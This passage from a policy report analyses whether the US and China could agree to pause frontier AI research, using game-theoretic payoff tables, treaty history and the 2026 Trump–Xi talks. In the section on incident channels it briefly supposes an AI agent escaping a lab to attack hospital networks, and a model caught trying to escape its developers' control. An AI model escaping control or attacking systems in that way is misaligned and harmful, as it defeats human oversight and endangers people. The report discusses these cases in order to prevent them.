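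The Oxford report also discusses how hard it is to prove that something is not happening. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared building, but they cannot show that no other building exists. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the scenario's designers disagreed when modelling secret projects and remain substantially uncertain about them. The estimate that governments could find 98.5 per cent of chips is therefore much less secure than its precision suggests.

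Limits on research are even harder to verify, because a new training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, informants and intelligence, which would be easier because they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs. These measures might expose a large programme, but would probably miss a few people working quietly until they needed many chips.

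### Whether China would cheat

In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, quoted the remark while arguing for talks. Bessent expected China to refuse to stop, but others fear that it would sign an agreement and then break it.

Plan A argues that China would have good reason to sign, because it shares some of the American worries about AI and an enforced tie is better than losing. But the United States would have less to gain from a tie. If the pause instead preserved the American lead, China would gain less and be more tempted to cheat. In Gan's game, if the leader would have 55 per cent of strategic control in a race and keeps that share during the pause, the agreement lasts until month 10.8 instead of 18.9.

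Neither proposal relies on Chinese honesty, and Gan assumes that both states will cheat whenever it benefits them. Past treaties support that assumption. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its weapons programme. A 1987 treaty between the Soviet Union and the United States did have inspections, and the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it by 1991. Missiles are much easier to count than algorithms, so the missile treaty is most encouraging for the parts of an AI agreement that deal with chips.

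The agreement would also have to deter the United States. In his main example, Gan assumes that China would always have 12 months to answer an American breakout. If that window also shrank as computing power grew, cooperation would last only until month 12.4. Chinese officials would have as much reason as American ones to insist on inspections.

### Whether larger fines would keep states out

A treaty could punish violations with a fine as well as the threat of a renewed race. In Gan's game, as in Becker's formula, a larger penalty would allow less monitoring. But inspectors make mistakes, and the risk of being wrongly fined a large sum could deter an honest state from joining.

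Gan assumes that every discovery is correct. The next table recalculates his payoffs at the start of the pause with a 5 per cent chance that a complying state is fined by mistake. The pause continues if that happens, and refusing to join is still worth 1.0.

| Fine | Chance of discovery needed | Cost of monitoring | Value of joining and complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.60 | 1.85 |
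| 5 | 13% | 0.32 | 1.93 |
| 20 | 8% | 0.18 | 1.32 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.16 | 0.84 |

A moderate fine makes joining more attractive because it saves more on monitoring than the state expects to lose through mistakes. If the fine exceeds about 27 units, the state would rather race than join, even though it intends to comply. A government that expects its successors to break the agreement would refuse to join at a lower fine. A penalty on holdouts could offset this if it were heavy enough to affect a great power.

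Someone would also have to collect the fine from a nuclear power. The injured state can resume research without a court or a payment from the violator, and it benefits from doing so. Resuming research is therefore the more believable punishment, provided the injured state is still willing to race.

### Whether a state that understood the danger would join

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade a government, since governments act on much smaller risks in the nuclear industry and elsewhere. On this view, a government that refuses misunderstands its own interests, and evidence may persuade it where penalties would not.

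Gan's payoffs can test the argument, because in his example racing against a paused rival raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent. Each government values control at 4 and survival at only 1, which seems low for one that takes extinction seriously. The table shows what happens if both governments value survival more and everything else stays the same.

| Value of survival | Would the state race against a paused rival if nobody could check? | Would it restart after discovering a breakout? |
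|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 to 8 | Yes | No |
| Above 8 | No | No |

MIRI's argument holds in the last row. A state that values survival at more than twice the value of complete control does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. It would want the agreement and would comply without inspections.

The middle row is a problem for the argument. Each of these governments would try to win if the other had stopped, but fears a mutual race too much to resume its own research if the other cheats. The threat to resume, which supports Gan's agreement, is therefore not credible, however good the monitoring is. The states are in a game of chicken, and the treaty would need another punishment, such as trade penalties or force.

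Gan finds the same difficulty when he replaces his illustrative risks with those from his model of AI development, in which an immediate race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At first, a leader that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting than to race. Its threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

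Greater awareness of the danger could therefore weaken an agreement before it makes one unnecessary. Both governments also have to recognize the danger, as in the Leuven model. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They propose starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, which would let the two governments test inspections before either had to give up its research.

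## The United States–China talks on AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, warn each other about serious incidents and, by the American account, keep humans involved in military decisions. These first steps were much smaller than either proposal for a pause, and neither government agreed to slow its research.

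### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). A few days later China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Rivals can agree on that danger fairly easily because neither gains when a terrorist succeeds. Frontier research is harder to discuss because each government sees its own progress as protection against the other.

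Officials from the two countries had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden. Diplomats and science officials shaped that round, but trade negotiators took over most of the coordination in 2026, according to analysts at Fudan University. The analysts expected the new talks to give more weight to trade and to cover both export controls and the governance of AI models. In July the two governments were planning talks for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026).

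One advantage of putting trade officials in charge is that they can offer concessions. The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in return for limits on Chinese research, though it has never tied the controls to such limits. But AI talks that depend on trade officials may stop when trade relations break down, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed to. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House list, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

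| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning of incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |

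China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

The main disagreement was over what to call the technology. The Trump administration now calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to use the new term.

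If the talks ever turned to limits, the name "SI" could make it unclear what a ban would cover. Superintelligence usually means systems that do not yet exist, but the administration's use of "SI" also includes existing software as simple as a spam filter. Trump said after the November meeting that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Negotiators could avoid the problem by limiting something they can count, such as the computing operations in a training run.

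### The two governments' positions on slowing down

In June, Bessent told an audience that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November he gave the same warning as Bessent, saying that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

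These remarks contain two different arguments against a pause. Bessent's September claim that America can't pause because China won't is about China's behaviour, and an agreement that inspectors could check would answer it. Trump's remark is about what the winner gains. A government that believes the winner takes everything, and that it is winning, has a reason to race even if its rival has verifiably stopped. Bessent also made this argument in November, when he said that the United States "must stay ahead". Inspections alone would therefore not satisfy an American government that wants to keep its lead.

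Chinese officials talk more about control. In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

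None of this commits China to slower development, since a government can promise to control its systems while building them as fast as it can. Chinese policy also aims to spread AI quickly. A State Council plan from August 2025 set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Although those targets concern the use of AI rather than frontier research, they would make a general slowdown awkward for Chinese officials to defend.

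The two governments also disagree about where any rules should be written. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, a meeting of Pacific Rim leaders, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bilateral talks avoid this dispute for now. A wider agreement, which would need other countries' help to deny chips to holdouts, would bring it back.

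Some of the pressure to go further has come from the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, less than two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington. He proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

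Companies can admit evaluators on their own. However, Felstead warned that an agreement among American companies to slow down could break antitrust law, so that step may need help from Congress or regulators. International cooperation requires the American and Chinese governments. In September they agreed only to talk, which falls well short of setting a common pace.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

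In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the American aims for the dialogue were to protect both countries from shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. The plan contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), ChinaTechNews.com's summary of a CNBC report.

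Six days later, and three days before the summit, the Commerce Department issued its restrictions on Chinese access to rented chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Beijing did not withdraw from the talks, and Xi met Trump as planned. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm, hour-long meeting on 19 November. The timing suggests that neither government had made progress on AI depend on the other's chip policy.

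Bessent reported the most specific result after he returned, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent considered this one of the main achievements of the trip. In the Chinese account, Xi spoke only of human control over AI in general. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

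It goes further, at least on paper, than the November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described its scope in two ways. If humans must take part in "any" military decision, the rule would cover a drone that chooses its own target. If they must take part only in launching what he also called a "major military operation", a commander could approve an invasion and leave thousands of later decisions to machines. The difference matters to both countries' armed forces. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

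Trump's language changed between the summits. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 20 November he said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and he told a reporter that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A halt to frontier research would probably fail that test, because much of AI companies' market value depends on what investors expect from future models.

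The leaders planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Neither government appears to have published the results of the dialogue's November round by early December.

### A limit, a check and a penalty

To change either government's decision to race, an agreement would need to limit research, provide a way to check compliance and penalize breaches. The 2026 agreements do none of these. The dialogue requires the governments to exchange views. The incident channel lets them exchange warnings, but a government that kept an incident secret would face no agreed penalty.

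The military agreement comes closest to a limit, but it restricts the use of AI, not its development. A country could build superintelligence without breaking the agreement, provided a human approved any major attack. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, unlike the number of chips in a building, which an inspector can count. A rival watching a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision for an hour or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

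Talks of this kind do not change the payoffs in the pause-or-race table, so both states still race. Talks can matter more in a trust game. With a penalty of 1.5 on both states, a state does better to pause once it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will pause. If a summit raised each side's confidence from 40 to 60 per cent, both would switch from racing to pausing.

However, a simple promise to pause may not raise confidence. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in some trust games, a player wants the other to cooperate whatever the player itself plans to do. Here, a state that intends to pause gets 3 if its rival pauses and 0 if its rival races, while a state that intends to race gets 2.5 if its rival pauses and 0.5 if its rival races. Either kind of state would therefore promise to pause, so its rival learns nothing from the promise. This is a reason to judge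 the summits by what the two governments let each other check, and so far they have not agreed to any checks.

### What an incident channel can do

A channel for incidents is instead meant to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began breaking into American hospital networks, American officials would see an attack coming from China and might retaliate before learning that the Chinese government was also trying to stop it. Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government.

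The value of a warning depends on how likely an attacker is to send a false one. Suppose American officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that such an attack is deliberate. Suppose also that China would report a real accident 80 per cent of the time and would falsely claim an accident after 20 per cent of deliberate attacks.

| What American officials hear | Chance that the attack was deliberate |
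|---|---|
| No channel exists | 30% |
| China reports an accident | 10% |
| China stays silent | 63% |

Reporting an accident makes retaliation much less likely, but silence becomes more alarming than it was before the channel existed. If an attacker would claim an accident as often as an honest government would report one, American officials would learn nothing from the call and would still put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent.

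There is a realistic risk that one government will stay silent in a crisis. China cut off several military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may also hesitate to report an AI accident because the report would reveal how capable its systems are, or because its own laboratories have not told it what happened. In September the two countries' militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which could give officials a second way to reach each other.

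The channel could also make a mistaken attack on an AI project less likely. In the earlier example of intelligence warnings, a phone call might have prevented some of the strikes on harmless projects. But the channel as announced covers incidents, so a government worried about a large new data centre would have to ask about it in the dialogue and decide whether to believe the answer.

Over time, the exchanges could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. This matters because, in the Leuven model, a mutual pause requires both governments to be sufficiently afraid of a catastrophe. A rival's warning is weak evidence, since each government would like to frighten the other into slowing down. A testing method is more persuasive because the recipient can use it on its own models. For example, Chinese researchers could run an American test on a Chinese model and find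 that it tried to escape their control, without having to trust American officials.

Sharing tests carries a risk, because a good test of a dangerous skill can also help a developer train a model to have that skill. The two governments could start by sharing tests of whether a model obeys its operators and leave out tests of its ability to design weapons.

Analysts who followed the Shenzhen meeting expected modest steps. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wanted officials on both sides to communicate more so they could put the leaders' existing understandings into practice. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, thought the two governments might build trust by beginning with subjects less contentious than AI and chips, such as farm trade. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the United States needed to deal with the friction its new chip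 rules had caused.

An exchange of testing methods and an incident channel fit these expectations, because neither requires a government to give up any research. To make the channel work, officials would have to decide what counts as a serious incident, who answers the call and how soon each side must report.
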